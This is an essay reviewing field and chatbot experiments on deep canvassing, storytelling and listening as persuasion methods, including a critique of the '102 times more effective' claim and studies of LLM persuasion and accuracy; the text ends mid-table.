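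Earlier accounts of the trial differ on which script worked and when. In the doctoral dissertation *Changing Dominant Carceral Attitudes*, Brock-Petroshius counted more than 1,400 deep canvassing conversations in mostly white neighborhoods and described the two scripts as about equally effective, with limited effects that remained at two months. But in a conference report with the same main title, Brock-Petroshius (2024) stated that only the script that left out race increased support for reducing the jail population at one week. By two months that effect had gone, and only the script about racism was effective.

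These differences may come from the choice of outcome or analysis, but a result that changes this much between write-ups is a poor basis for choosing one script over the other. The three accounts agree more closely on the broader finding that the canvass had some effect and that this effect was limited once opponents had made their case.

### The results side by side

The standardized effects below are intent-to-treat effects. The People's Action figures count supporters or votes and are not on the same scale.

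| Issue and year | Mode | Sample | Effect | Last measurement | Authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transgender people, Miami, 2015 | Door | 501 reached | 0.16 | 3 months | Broockman and Kalla |
| Abortion, Los Angeles, 2015 | Door | About 450 reached | About zero | Later surveys | Broockman and colleagues |
| Transgender people, four cities, 2016: stories and video | Door | 1,858 reached, including video-only and placebo groups | 0.08 | 1 month | Kalla and Broockman |
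| Same experiment: video only | Door | As above | 0.08 | 1 month | Kalla and Broockman |
| Transgender people, same four areas, 2016 | Phone | 2,637 reached | 0.04 | 1 month | Kalla and Broockman |
| Immigration, 2018: full conversation | Door | 2,374 reached, including no-stories and placebo groups | 0.08 | About 4.5 months | Kalla and Broockman |
| Same experiment: no stories | Door | As above | 0.02, not significant | About 4.5 months | Kalla and Broockman |
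| Immigrants and health care, 2019 | Door | 2,838 reached | About 8 new supporters per 100 conversations | About 5 months | People's Action, with Kalla and Broockman |
| Presidential vote, 2020 (not randomized) | Phone | 695 conversations | 3.1 points of margin | About 6 days | People's Action, with Kalla and Broockman |
| Jail policy, Los Angeles County | Canvass | More than 1,400 conversations | Increase at 1 week, limited later | 6 months | Brock‐Petroshius and Gilens |

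### The claim of "102 times"

In its September 15 press release, *First-of-its-kind study confirms deep canvassing can move undecided voters*, People's Action announced that its 2020 phone calls were an estimated 102 times more effective per person than the average presidential persuasion program. The same day, Common Dreams' *Groundbreaking Study Shows 'Deep Listening' Over 100 Times More Effective* (2020) repeated the number but described the comparison as one with "brief interactions" in ordinary door-knocking and phone-banking. By late October the number was in the title of a MetaFilter discussion, *102 times more effective than traditional electioneering efforts* (2020). In their statement for the press release, Kalla and Broockman did not use the number, but said that the conversations had moved voters "where many other tactics have failed".

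People's Action cited *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) for the effect of an average program, but the organization's summary does not include the calculation. Dividing 3.1 by 102 gives about 0.03, so the average program would have to gain a campaign about 0.03 points, or three votes for every 10,000 people it contacts.

Kalla and Broockman combined 40 existing studies of mail, phone calls, canvassing and advertisements, and added nine experiments of their own. In general elections, contact within two months of election day changed the vote by an average of 0.13 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.29 to 0.55. Their best guess was that such contact persuades about one voter in 800, which they considered zero in practice. Their own experiments, all on door-to-door canvassing, also averaged zero.

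Dividing 3.1 by 0.13 gives 24, far below 102. But no ratio of this kind means much, because the denominator is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The ratio would be about six if the denominator were at the top of its confidence interval, could be in the thousands if it were near zero, and would be meaningless if it were negative.

The two numbers are also in different units. People's Action measured Biden's margin over Trump, while Kalla and Broockman measured a candidate's share of the vote. When one voter switches from Trump to Biden, Biden's total rises by one but his margin rises by two. Expressing both effects as margins cuts the ratio from 24 to 12.

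Timing makes a much bigger difference. People's Action called voters in July and surveyed them within about a week, more than three months before the election. Kalla and Broockman had separately examined ordinary contact made more than two months before an election, with effects measured immediately. The average effect was 2.1 points of vote share, or about 4.3 points of margin, which is more than the 3.1 points from the deep canvassing calls.

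This shows that an effect of 3.1 points is not unusual at that stage of a campaign when the survey comes so soon. It doesn't show that ordinary contact works better, because the average of 2.1 has a wide confidence interval that just includes zero, and the studies behind it tested mail and advertisements in other years. Voters in 2020 may also have been harder to persuade, because their opinions of Trump had barely changed since he took office.

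Such early effects also tend to disappear. In one study that Kalla and Broockman reviewed, the effect of television advertisements on voters fell from 5.4 points to −0.2 when researchers measured it again later. In another, the effect of mail fell from 3.0 points to −0.7. People's Action reported only one survey after its calls, so its result can't show whether any of the effect lasted until November.

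Another reason to doubt the comparison is that the same calculation also produces a large ratio for conventional canvassing. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *What campaigns need to know about the difficulty of persuading*, describe how Working America, a canvassing organization, used early experiments to find out which voters it could persuade. In one state this gained it an additional 5.6 votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race, with a conventional script about issues and candidates' records. Dividing 5.6 by the same 0.03 would make Working America's conventional canvassing more than 180 times as effective as the conventional canvassing used as the baseline.

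The near-zero average is also the wrong benchmark for most deep canvassing, which is about issues. In a general election, voters can follow their party, and by the last weeks they have heard most of what a campaign could tell them. On ballot measures, which carry no party labels, Kalla and Broockman found that ordinary contact moved the vote by 3.2 points on average. The full deep canvassing conversation in 2018 raised support for immigration policies by less, 2.2 points, although the studies differ too much for a close comparison.

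How much the stories add probably depends on the subject. On immigration, where many people have firm views, a conventional set of arguments had no detectable effect, but the same arguments combined with stories did. On less familiar questions, arguments alone may produce much of the effect. The ballot measures are the place to start for a benchmark for conversations about AI risk, since AI risk is not a choice between two parties' candidates.

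### Why the effect shrank after Miami

Kalla and Broockman think inexperience is the main reason the later effects were smaller. Unlike the Los Angeles LGBT Center, none of the seven organizations in the later experiments had tried this kind of canvassing before. Before the 2016 experiments, the researchers registered their view that these would take place in "a much less favorable implementation context". Researchers in other fields have also found that programs tend to have smaller effects when new organizations adopt them on a larger scale.

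Because they wrote this down in advance, it is more convincing than an excuse made afterward. But chance may also have enlarged the Miami estimate. The standard errors were about 0.04 in Miami and 0.025 in the four cities, so the difference of 0.08 between the two estimates has a standard error of nearly 0.05. If the two programs were equally effective, chance would produce a gap at least this large a little less than one time in ten.

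The topic of conversation can explain only part of the drop. Kalla and Broockman suggest that attitudes toward immigrants may be more settled than attitudes toward transgender people, which could explain the smaller effect in 2018. That would not explain the equally small effect in the four cities, where the canvassers talked about transgender people. Another obvious reason for the smaller effect of the phone calls is that they did not take place in person.

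To find out how much experience matters, researchers would have to randomly assign voters to experienced and inexperienced canvassers within one trial. Until someone does, a group planning its first deep canvass should expect an effect closer to 0.08 than to 0.16. A group that applies the method to a new subject should allow for the possibility that it may have no effect, as happened with abortion.

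### How independent the evidence is

The table's ten rows come from eight evaluations. Broockman and Kalla, together or with colleagues, worked on seven of them, including the one that was not randomized. The other, the Los Angeles jail trial, was by a separate team. Other researchers have tested conversations led by chatbots, as in *Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents* (Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues, 2026), but those tests can't confirm that human canvassers would get the same results.

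The overlap extends beyond the analysis, because the New Conversation Initiative, a group that helps organizations develop deep canvassing programs, worked on the 2018 immigration experiment and both People's Action campaigns. Several of the successful trials therefore share advisers, a survey design and a way of refining scripts before the trial starts. That is a sensible way to build a program, but it is still unclear how well the method would work when used by people who have only read about it.

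None of this is a reason to suspect the data. Kalla and Broockman registered their main analyses in advance, and they have published results that disappointed campaigners, including the abortion trial and the finding that most campaign contact in general elections has no effect. But any research team makes many small decisions about partners, questions and statistical methods, and if one of those decisions inflates the effect, repeating the experiment with the same team will inflate it again.

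Brock-Petroshius called the jail trial action research, and a community organization that wanted the policy did the canvassing. Still, the researchers had less invested in deep canvassing's reputation, and their trial gives the clearest warning about how long the effects last. One trial on one difficult subject cannot establish that independent teams get weaker results, but nobody outside Broockman and Kalla's circle has yet confirmed that a conversation with a human canvasser changes attitudes for half a year.

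### What a small effect means for a campaign

Kalla and Broockman warn against overstating their results. Many social psychologists would call an effect of 0.08 small, and a campaign would need a very large number of conversations to produce a noticeable change in public opinion or an election.

If the conversation adds 2.2 supporters of a policy for every 100 people who come to the door, as estimated in the 2018 experiment, a campaign has to talk to about 45 people to gain one supporter. The canvassers reached 30 percent of the people on their list, so 45 conversations require a list of about 150 names. The conversations averaged 11 minutes, so 45 of them take more than eight hours, not counting walking and unanswered doors. To raise support by one percentage point in a county of 500,000 voters, canvassers would need to reach about 227,000 of them. These figures are rough, because the true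 gain could be anywhere from nothing to about 4.5 supporters per 100 people.

At the same rates, 3,000 doors would yield about 20 new supporters. Melanie Mitchell, the North Carolina canvasser, believed she had won over that many people on abortion after knocking on slightly more doors. Her estimate was at least realistic if the method had its usual effect, though the only trial on abortion found no effect.

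People's Action made its results look bigger by comparing the effect of a conversation with the outcome of an election. It pointed out that 3.1 points was more than Trump's 2016 margin in several battleground states, and said this "would translate to 108 electoral votes". That would be true only if nearly every voter in those states had the conversation. The organization planned more than 200,000 conversations before the election. At 3.1 votes of margin per 100 conversations, and if the effect did not fade, they would have added a total of about 6,200 votes to Biden's margin across seven states.

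A campaign may still decide that deep canvassing is worth the effort, because few other methods have changed public opinion for months in a field experiment. The realistic alternative may be an advertisement whose effect is gone in a week, and in a close vote a few thousand people can matter. The method may help a campaign less once its opponents learn it too. Kalla and Broockman note that two competing deep canvasses might cancel each other out on policy but leave each side more tolerant of the other.

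The arithmetic is different for someone who wants to discuss AI risk with acquaintances and has no election to win. Suppose the effect on people who entered the immigration conversation, 0.12, carried over in full to this subject. If opinion were evenly split, 20 conversations would move about one additional person to the other side. Most of the other 19 people would keep their opinion or change it too slightly for either speaker to notice.

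## Which ingredient does the work: stories or listening

The 2018 immigration trial varied stories and listening together, so it could not show whether the stories changed attitudes on their own or only because someone had listened first. The video-only conversations of 2016 could not settle this either, because canvassers still discussed the video with the voter.

Whether stories or listening persuade people affects how best to spend ten minutes with someone who disagrees. A patient friend with no special story to tell could be persuasive if listening is what matters, but would need a good story if stories are.

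### A trial that varied the two separately

Santoro, Broockman, Kalla and Porat (2025), in *Listen for a change*, set out to separate the effects of stories and listening. In their experiment, 1,485 people in the United States talked by video for about ten minutes about unauthorized immigration with professional canvassers working for the researchers. According to Aharon (2025), in *Does Listening Really Change Minds*, a press article from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, they discussed whether unauthorized immigrants should pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents.

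The researchers independently randomized whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and whether the canvasser practiced high-quality, nonjudgmental listening while the participant gave opinions. This produced four kinds of conversation: story with listening, story alone, listening alone, and neither. Participants answered questions right after the call and again five weeks later.

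With four groups, the researchers could estimate what the earlier trials could not:

added effect of listening = effect of the story with listening − effect of the story without it

Santoro and colleagues found that a story reduced prejudice and changed views on policy just as much when the canvasser had not practiced high-quality listening as when they had. The change was still there after five weeks. If listening prepares people to accept a story, the story should have had a larger effect when the canvasser practiced high-quality listening.

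Participants who received high-quality listening thought better of the canvasser and gave more thought to what they heard, so the canvassers had not simply listened badly. Aharon adds that these participants were less defensive, which the paper's abstract does not mention. Most theories of why listening should persuade rely on these intermediate steps. At least two of them occurred in this trial, but persuasion did not increase.

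Several explanations are possible. Thinking harder helps a persuader only if the thoughts are favorable, and a person who has spent several minutes explaining an objection may think mostly about the objection. Being heard with respect may also make people more comfortable with the view they already hold. Or the story may have been good enough that people absorbed it whether or not they felt respected. The trial was not designed to distinguish between these explanations.

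The result deserves extra weight because Broockman and Kalla had given listening a central place in their own account of deep canvassing, so they probably had little motive to find it unnecessary. They also registered the plan for the trial before running it.

Still, "no added effect" means only that a trial of this size did not detect one. The added effect is a difference between two differences, which makes it harder to estimate than the effect of the story. If the four groups were equal in size and everybody answered, its margin of error would be about 0.20 standard deviations before any adjustment for people's earlier answers. Adjusting for those answers would shrink the margin to about 0.09 if they predicted later answers as well as they did in the 2015 abortion trial. The trial is therefore good evidence against a large boost from listening, but it could easily have missed a boost of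 0.05. A boost of that size would be worth having by the standards of doorstep persuasion, since the whole conversation about immigration moved the people who started it by 0.12.

### What a story does without a listener

One of the stories from this research was later used in an experiment with no listener. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compares chatbots with a strong human benchmark, a three-minute video of a teacher, chosen because it had been highly persuasive in the work by Santoro and colleagues. The teacher explains that he supports in-state tuition because he has taught excellent students who could not afford college due to their immigration status.

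Chen and colleagues recruited 5,198 people online and showed some of them this video and others a video unrelated to immigration. They then averaged answers to three questions, each on a five-point scale: whether undocumented immigrants should be eligible for in-state tuition, whether the government should help them pay for college, and whether they should receive the same benefits as citizens.

| When measured | Effect of the teacher's story, in scale points | Standard error |
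|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 0.349 | 0.031 |
| Five weeks later | 0.196 | 0.038 |

A little over half of the effect remained after five weeks. To compare this with the doorstep trials, we need the standard deviation of the answers, which is commonly between 1 and 1.3 points on a five-point scale. That would put the effect at roughly 0.27 to 0.35 standard deviations at first and 0.15 to 0.20 after five weeks, somewhat more than canvassers achieved in 2018 among people who entered the conversation. Immediately after the video, support for in-state tuition was about 13 percentage points higher than in the comparison group.

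So a recorded story can change attitudes for at least five weeks without anyone listening to the viewer. But the size of the effect should be discounted somewhat, because the researchers picked a story that had already done well. The viewers had also signed up for an online survey, which gave them good reason to watch the whole three-minute video, and about a third of them did not return for the second survey. The survey questions also matched what the teacher talked about more closely than the broad 2018 index matched the canvassers' script.

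It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from the storytelling itself. Viewers of the teacher's account hear that some very good students cannot go to college because of their immigration status, which many may never have considered. The comparison group did not hear this at all. To measure what the storytelling adds, researchers would have to give that group the same information in a plain paragraph.

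### Which kind of story

A deep canvassing script contains several kinds of story. Kalla and Broockman (2023), in *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice*, distinguish three strategies that earlier trials had used together:

- Analogic perspective-taking asks voters to recall a parallel experience of their own.
- Vicarious perspective-giving asks voters to tell the story of someone they know from that group.
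- Perspective-getting has voters hear about the experience of a member of the group.

Kalla and Broockman combined field experiments with a survey experiment and found the most support for perspective-getting, in which the voter mainly has to pay attention. In the other two strategies they compared, the voter does most of the talking.

This result was awkward for the method's inventors, who believed that voters were persuaded by telling their own stories, as Nancy seemed to be when she talked about her memory of racism. But a voter's own story is the part of the conversation a canvasser is most likely to notice, and someone listening quietly to a story may be changing just as much without showing it.

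The two lines of work are consistent with each other. If most of the effect comes from what the voter hears, it makes sense that the quality of the canvasser's listening adds little and that a video can replace the conversation. However, the two lines of work are not independent, since Broockman and Kalla took part in both.

The person telling the story does not seem to need a special connection with the voter. In *Shared Demographic Characteristics Do Not Reliably Facilitate Persuasion in Interpersonal Conversations*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) analyzed eight experiments and found that canvassers were not reliably more persuasive when they shared demographic traits with the voter. One of the experiments, on abortion in Maine, had an estimated effect of 0.06, compared with 0.10 for the 2018 immigration conversation in the same analysis. The Maine result makes the outlook for abortion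 conversations a little better than the Los Angeles canvass alone suggests.

The teller also doesn't have to be the person in the story. The teacher talked about his students, and the canvassers in the 2025 trial told a story about an immigrant. Each story was about a particular person, harmed or helped by the policy under discussion, whose situation the voter could picture.

### The case for listening

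Psychologists who study listening have reached more favorable conclusions, mostly by asking a different question. Guy Itzchakov and Kenneth DeMarree describe the typical experiment in *Attitudes in an interpersonal context* (2022). A participant talks about their attitude toward a topic while another person, either a second participant or someone working for the researchers, listens well or less well. The researchers then look for changes in the speaker.

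The proposed mechanism is psychological safety, the sense that one can speak freely without being rejected for it. In this theory, speakers who feel safe find the weak points in their own position, so nobody has to argue with them.

Itzchakov, Netta Weinstein and colleagues tested this in four experiments on disagreement, reported in *Listening to Understand* (2024). Speakers who felt well listened to by someone who disagreed with them reported less polarized attitudes toward the topic than speakers with a moderate or poor listener, and were more willing to talk to that person again. The effect seemed to come partly from self-insight, an open and curious reflection on one's own attitude. *Deep Listening Training to Bridge Divides* (2025) also links listening to attitude change, through self-insight and a feeling of closeness between the speakers.

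Those disagreements were mild. The listener in the 2024 experiments expressed disagreement only briefly and did not belong to an opposing group. Itzchakov, Navon and colleagues (2025), in *Harmony in Political Discourse*, took up the harder case of conversations between people on opposite sides of American politics, in three experiments:

1. Participants recalled a real conversation with someone from the other party. The researchers asked some to pick one in which the other person had listened attentively and without judgment, others to pick one with a poor listener, and the rest simply to recall a conversation.
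2. Participants imagined such a conversation. For some, the description included a good listener, while for others it did not mention listening.
3. Participants watched a five-minute video of a person listening, either very well or in a mostly silent and neutral way, and imagined talking politics with someone who behaved like that.

The researchers pooled the results:

| Outcome | Effect of high-quality listening (d) | Statistically significant? |
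|---|---|---|
| Openness during the conversation | 0.74 | Yes |
| Willingness to interact with people from the other party | 0.20 | Yes |
| Feelings toward people from the other party | 0.03 | No |

If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.74 moves a person from the 50th percentile of the comparison group to about the 77th, an effect of 0.20 to the 58th, and an effect of 0.03 only to the 51st. The 0.20 figure is less reliable than it looks, because the effect on willingness was 0.28 in the second experiment but only 0.07 in the third, which was the largest and the only one the researchers had registered in advance.

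Itzchakov and colleagues argue that openness could still improve feelings toward the other side indirectly, since participants who felt more open also tended to feel warmer. In the third experiment, this indirect effect was 0.23 points on a seven-point scale. But listening also had a negative direct effect of 0.32 points, which the researchers had not expected and could not explain, so people with the good listener were very slightly colder toward the other party overall. The researchers also did not randomly assign openness, so people who are open in a conversation may have disliked their opponents less to begin with.

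In the third experiment, participants who had imagined the good listener were more likely to say that their attitude had changed (d = 0.24), although their feelings toward the other party had not warmed. This suggests that a friendly conversation can more easily make people feel they have changed their minds than actually change them.

The researchers acknowledge that these experiments involved no actual conversation, and imagining a superb listener differs from having one. Asking people to recall a good listener may also lead them to recall a nicer acquaintance or a gentler topic. The paper also reports 379 participants for the first experiment in one place and 450, with none excluded, in another.

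The quality of listening can be harder to vary in live conversations than in imagined ones. *The effects of listening on speaker and listener while talking about character*, a large collaboration in which some participants were trained to listen, found only small differences between trained and untrained listeners. Both groups listened well. The researchers had predicted that the training would make speakers less anxious, but it did not. They suggest that the topic, people's strengths of character, was so pleasant that nobody needed help to listen. Training may matter more when the speaker is saying something the listener dislikes.

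Research on respect points in a similar direction, though it supports stories as much as listening. In *Personal experiences bridge moral and political divides better than facts* (2021), Emily Kubin, Curtis Puryear, Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray reported 15 studies of moral disagreement, using material that included surveys, conversations about guns, comments on YouTube videos about abortion and transcripts of television interviews. People generally expected facts to earn their opponents' respect, but opponents showed more respect for views based on personal experience, especially experience of harm, and saw those views as more rational. Kubin and her colleagues measured how people regard an opponent, and a person can gain respect for someone without changing their mind about gun control.

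### How far the results conflict

Comparing the outcomes resolves much of the apparent conflict. Santoro and colleagues found that listening improved people's view of the persuader, and Itzchakov and colleagues found that it made people feel more open, so the two teams broadly agree on what listening does for the conversation itself. Neither team found that it improved attitudes toward the group under discussion, immigrants in one case and political opponents in the other.

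*Listening to Understand* is harder to reconcile with the 2025 trial, because its speakers did report a change in their attitudes. But becoming less polarized is different from moving toward the other person's view, and Santoro and colleagues were looking for movement in one direction. If one person rates a policy at −3 and another at +3, and a good conversation moves them to −2 and +2, both have become less extreme, but average support for the policy is the same as before.

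This explanation has limits. If most participants had begun as opponents of the policy, a general softening of views would have looked like persuasion. The canvassers also had a case to make, while the listener in a laboratory experiment usually says very little. A speaker who explores doubts in front of a neutral listener might become guarded again if they realize the listener wants something.

The comparison conditions differ as well. Laboratory studies often compare excellent listening with poor listening, in which the listener avoids eye contact, asks no questions and judges openly. In the third 2025 experiment, participants rated even the neutral listener only 3.8 out of 9, against 7.5 for the good one. The canvassers in the trial by Santoro and colleagues were professionals, and presumably stayed civil when they were not practicing high-quality listening. If so, the trial shows that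 excellent listening adds little to ordinary courtesy. It did not test how much damage contempt or constant interruption does, and many political arguments, online or at family dinners, fall well short of ordinary courtesy.

The setting may matter most. Chen and colleagues, borrowing from the political scientist John Zaller, describe persuasion as two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. People who have signed up for a study, usually for pay, will generally stay on a video call for ten minutes even with a mediocre listener. Nearly everyone assigned to hear the story therefore hears it, and the trial measures how listening affects acceptance. At a door, people can end the conversation whenever they like, and in the 2018 immigration trial roughly a third of those who answered never reached the first rating.

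Listening could help a canvasser a good deal by keeping people in the conversation until the story comes. This is an inference that no trial has tested. A trial could randomize listening at the door and record how many people stay to hear the story. If good listening raised the share who stay from 60 to 75 percent, the average effect on everyone reached would rise by a quarter, even if listening had no effect on the people who would have stayed anyway.

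### What a listener can expect

Someone who listens well to a person with a different view can expect that person to enjoy the conversation more, think better of the listener and speak less cautiously. Weaker evidence suggests that the person will also be more willing to talk again. Listening alone gives the person little reason to adopt the listener's opinion, and the best available trial showed no sign that listening makes a good story more convincing.

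The friendliness of the conversation is therefore a poor guide to its effect. A person who says "you've given me a lot to think about" may mean it and still hold the same view a month later. In the 2025 trial, people who received no special listening liked the canvasser less than those who did, but changed their attitudes just as much.

A friend who listens can also use what the other person says to choose which story or fact to offer, and can drop an argument that answers a worry the person does not have. If listening persuades this way, the trial could not have measured the effect, because it randomly assigned whether participants heard a story, regardless of what they had said beforehand. The benefit would come from better-chosen content, so a listener who asked warm questions and then gave everyone the same speech would get none of it.

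Acquaintances can also talk many times, whereas canvassers usually get a single visit. Someone who wants to discuss AI risk with a colleague may have years to do it, so making the colleague even a little more willing to return to the subject could matter more than a slightly larger shift on the first day. Testing this would require following pairs of people through several conversations, and the listening experiments described here each covered only one.

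## What chatbot experiments show about stories and information

The 2025 trial of listening would have needed about 25,000 conversations, instead of 1,485, to bring its margin of error down to 0.05 standard deviations without adjusting for people's earlier answers. At ten minutes each, those conversations would take professional canvassers more than 4,000 hours, but a chatbot can complete them in weeks. Researchers can also change one of the chatbot's instructions while leaving the rest alone, and they get a transcript of every conversation, so they can check what it told people.

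Chatbots are useful for comparing stories with information. But a chatbot has no experiences of its own to talk about, and it can produce far more facts than any canvasser, so what works for a chatbot may not work for a person.

### Chatbots that imitate canvassers

Costello, Pennycook and colleagues tested the closest imitation of deep canvassing in *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*. They randomly assigned 1,108 American adults to discuss either immigration or smartphones with a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The smartphone conversation was a placebo with the same structure.

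Right after the immigration conversation, prejudice was 0.12 standard deviations lower than in the smartphone group, and support for pro-immigration policies was 0.14 higher. In 2018, human canvassers had about the same effect (0.12) on people who entered the conversation, though it was measured in later surveys. Five weeks after the chatbot conversation, in the middle of the 2024 election campaign, prejudice was 2.56 points lower on a 100-point scale (p = 0.005). The p-value implies a margin of error of about 1.8 points, so the lasting effect could be anywhere from about one point to about four. The paper's abstract gives no five-week figure for policy views.

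Costello and colleagues then searched the transcripts for exchanges that predicted a change in attitude. The best predictor was a sequence in which the chatbot asked about the participant's experience with immigration, the participant admitted to having none, and the chatbot told a story about a particular immigrant. Exchanges that contained only information did not predict change. This fits the finding from human trials that what people hear matters more than what they tell. But the researchers did not randomly assign participants to this exchange, and people who readily admit that they know little about a subject may be easier to persuade by any method.

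Neither Broockman nor Kalla worked on this study, so it is some independent evidence that a deep canvassing conversation can reduce prejudice for weeks. Other attempts to automate the method have had less certain results. Offer-Westort and colleagues built a simpler chatbot for social media to reduce prejudice against transgender people. It detected the topic of a person's message and replied with a suitable prewritten text, either information or an account of someone else's experience. The estimated effects were positive and statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups. But people dropped out of the two groups at different rates, and the range of effects compatible with that dropout included zero.

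The experiment in *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?* (Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues, 2026) also lost many participants. In November 2024, it randomly assigned 2,877 American adults either to about six exchanges with GPT-4o about transgender rights or to no conversation. The chatbot's instructions followed the outline of a deep canvass: ask for the person's view, affirm their values, build common ground through shared values or simulated personal stories, make a case suited to those values, and finally suggest something the person could do. About 12 percent of the chatbot group dropped out before the first survey ended, compared with 1.5 percent of the other group. More than half of the participants in both groups then missed the second survey a week later.

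The estimates below come from the model that adjusts most fully for dropout and for differences between the groups.

| Outcome | Right after | One week later | 95% interval at one week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth toward transgender people (0–100) | 3.9 points | 1.7 points | −0.7 to 4.7 |
| Agreement with statements on rights | 0.09 SD | 0.09 SD | −0.02 to 0.20 |
| Willingness to act, such as signing a petition | 0.23 SD | 0.04 SD | −0.08 to 0.17 |
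| Index of all three | 0.22 SD | 0.10 SD | −0.02 to 0.23 |

Crabtree and colleagues conclude that the effects faded substantially. That is clearly true of willingness to act, where less than a fifth of the effect remained. The estimated effect on warmth fell by more than half. The estimated effect on agreement with the statements did not fall, but with only 1,155 people left in the sample, the researchers could no longer distinguish it from zero.

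The large initial effect on willingness to act may partly reflect how the conversation ended. In an example from the paper, the chatbot asked whether the participant might contact lawmakers or join an advocacy group, and the participant agreed. Minutes later, participants answered survey questions about similar actions. People who had just agreed to act would have found it awkward to answer that they wouldn't.

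The immigration study found a lasting effect at follow-up and the transgender study did not, but these results give little reason to think that only the first chatbot's effect lasted. The immigration result is compatible with a lasting effect of about 1 to 4 points, and the transgender result with anything from slightly below zero to nearly 5. The questions and groups differed, so the ranges are not strictly comparable.

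The transgender study also shows that a chatbot may not follow its instructions closely. GPT-4o was told to match its arguments to the moral values each participant had reported in a questionnaire. According to a second AI model that rated the transcripts, GPT-4o relied mainly on fairness in about nine out of ten conversations, whatever the participant cared about most. It used both of a participant's top two values in only 36 percent of conversations. Participants whose conversations better matched their values warmed more at first, but this association was gone a week later.

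### Eight strategies compared

A much larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, compared persuasion strategies directly in three experiments in Britain between December 2024 and May 2025. They report 76,977 participants, who were 42,357 individuals, some of whom took part more than once. In each text conversation, one of 19 language models tried to persuade a participant to support a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. They could leave after two turns and still be paid, but stayed for seven on average, or about nine minutes.

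The researchers randomly gave the chatbot one of eight instructions, or prompts. In a basic prompt, they told it only to be as persuasive as it could. In the information prompt, they told it to lead with facts, data and research findings that the person probably did not know. In others, they told it to use stories, appeal to moral values, point to what other people think, argue like a debater, or mix strategies freely.

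The prompt named "deep canvassing" covered only part of the method. Under it, the chatbot had to ask open questions, reflect the answers back and validate the person's emotions. Once it understood the person's view, it could bring in evidence or anecdotes. The prompt left out the exchange of personal experiences, which is the core of the method. The storytelling prompt included that exchange, but without the long period of listening first. A chatbot would have needed both prompts to follow the 2018 immigration script.

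The information prompt moved people the most, by 10.6 points on average. That was 27 percent more than the 8.3 points for the basic prompt, which gave the chatbot hardly any instructions. The next-best prompt beat the basic one by 1.4 points. The deep canvassing prompt, which told the chatbot to listen carefully, did significantly worse than the basic prompt, as did the one based on moral values.

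In the trial by Santoro and colleagues, listening added nothing, but here it seems to have made the chatbot less persuasive. A likely reason is that the conversations were limited to ten turns, so a chatbot that used the first few to ask questions had fewer left to make its case.

Participants did send more messages when the chatbot was prompted to listen. In the first set of conversations, those whose chatbot had no personal information about them sent an average of 7.9 messages under the deep canvassing prompt, 7.2 under the basic prompt and 6.8 under the information prompt. This is some evidence that good listening could help a canvasser keep a voter at the door, but it is limited because an open question invites a reply more than a paragraph of statistics does, and people may have sent more messages without becoming more interested.

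Hackenburg and colleagues also counted the checkable claims in the chatbots' messages. Across the eight prompts, those that produced more claims tended to persuade more, with each additional claim corresponding to about 0.3 points more persuasion. The correlation was 0.77, but with only eight prompts, its 95 percent interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99. The prompts also differed in tone and structure, and such differences may contribute to the correlation.

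### The cost in accuracy

Overall, the fact-checking system rated 81 percent of the claims as accurate. The information prompt lowered that share in the models it helped most. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 62 percent under the information prompt and 78 percent under the other prompts. For GPT-4.5, it fell from 70 to 56 percent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 percent in another.

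These chatbots were therefore more persuasive and less truthful, but the falsehoods may not have been what persuaded people. To test this, the researchers told one model that it could make up evidence. This did not make it more persuasive, but the test was weak because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. The researchers also found that, among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more false claims were no more persuasive. Plausibly, a model that has to produce many facts runs out of good ones. A person who tries to recall a dozen statistics in one conversation could have the same problem.

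### The information prompt in newer models

The advantage of the information prompt has not been consistent across models. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models in two experiments with 19,145 participants. In the first, with 12,988 people, they used exactly the same information prompt and compared it with a plain instruction to persuade. The chatbots argued either for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition or against raising the minimum wage to $15.

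The figures below are percentage-point increases in the share of people who took the chatbot's side, averaged over the two issues.

| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| Grok 4 | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 |

Each figure has a standard error of about 1.1 or 1.2 points, so the three gains could easily be due to chance, but the drop for GPT-4.1 probably is not. Across all four models, the information prompt made no clear difference. Chen and colleagues conclude from the two experiments combined that the prompt makes Claude and Grok more persuasive and GPT models substantially less persuasive.

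This result casts doubt on the ranking of strategies as a general rule. If the same instruction can help one model and hurt another, the deep canvassing prompt's poor result may also depend on the models tested, the newest of which dated from spring 2025. Information could still be persuasive, since the plain prompt also lets a model use facts freely. A newer model may already argue mostly from evidence when told only to persuade, in which case the extra instruction would add little or make it rely on evidence too heavily.

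### Taking apart the conversations about conspiracy theories

Other research has tried to change people's factual beliefs. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that talking with a chatbot made people less confident in conspiracy theories they believed, such as the claim that the moon landing was faked. The effects were 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations, several times larger than those of any deep canvass, and had barely changed two months later.

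Nobody knew which part of the conversation was responsible. The chatbot was polite and patient, seemed neutral, wrote at length and answered each person's reasons with evidence. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed or altered these features one at a time. Participants described a conspiracy theory they found convincing, explained why, and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The first experiment had 1,290 participants and used GPT-4, and the second had 903 and used GPT-5.2.

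| Experiment | What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|---|
| First | Nothing | 10.9 |
| First | Told the chatbot to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
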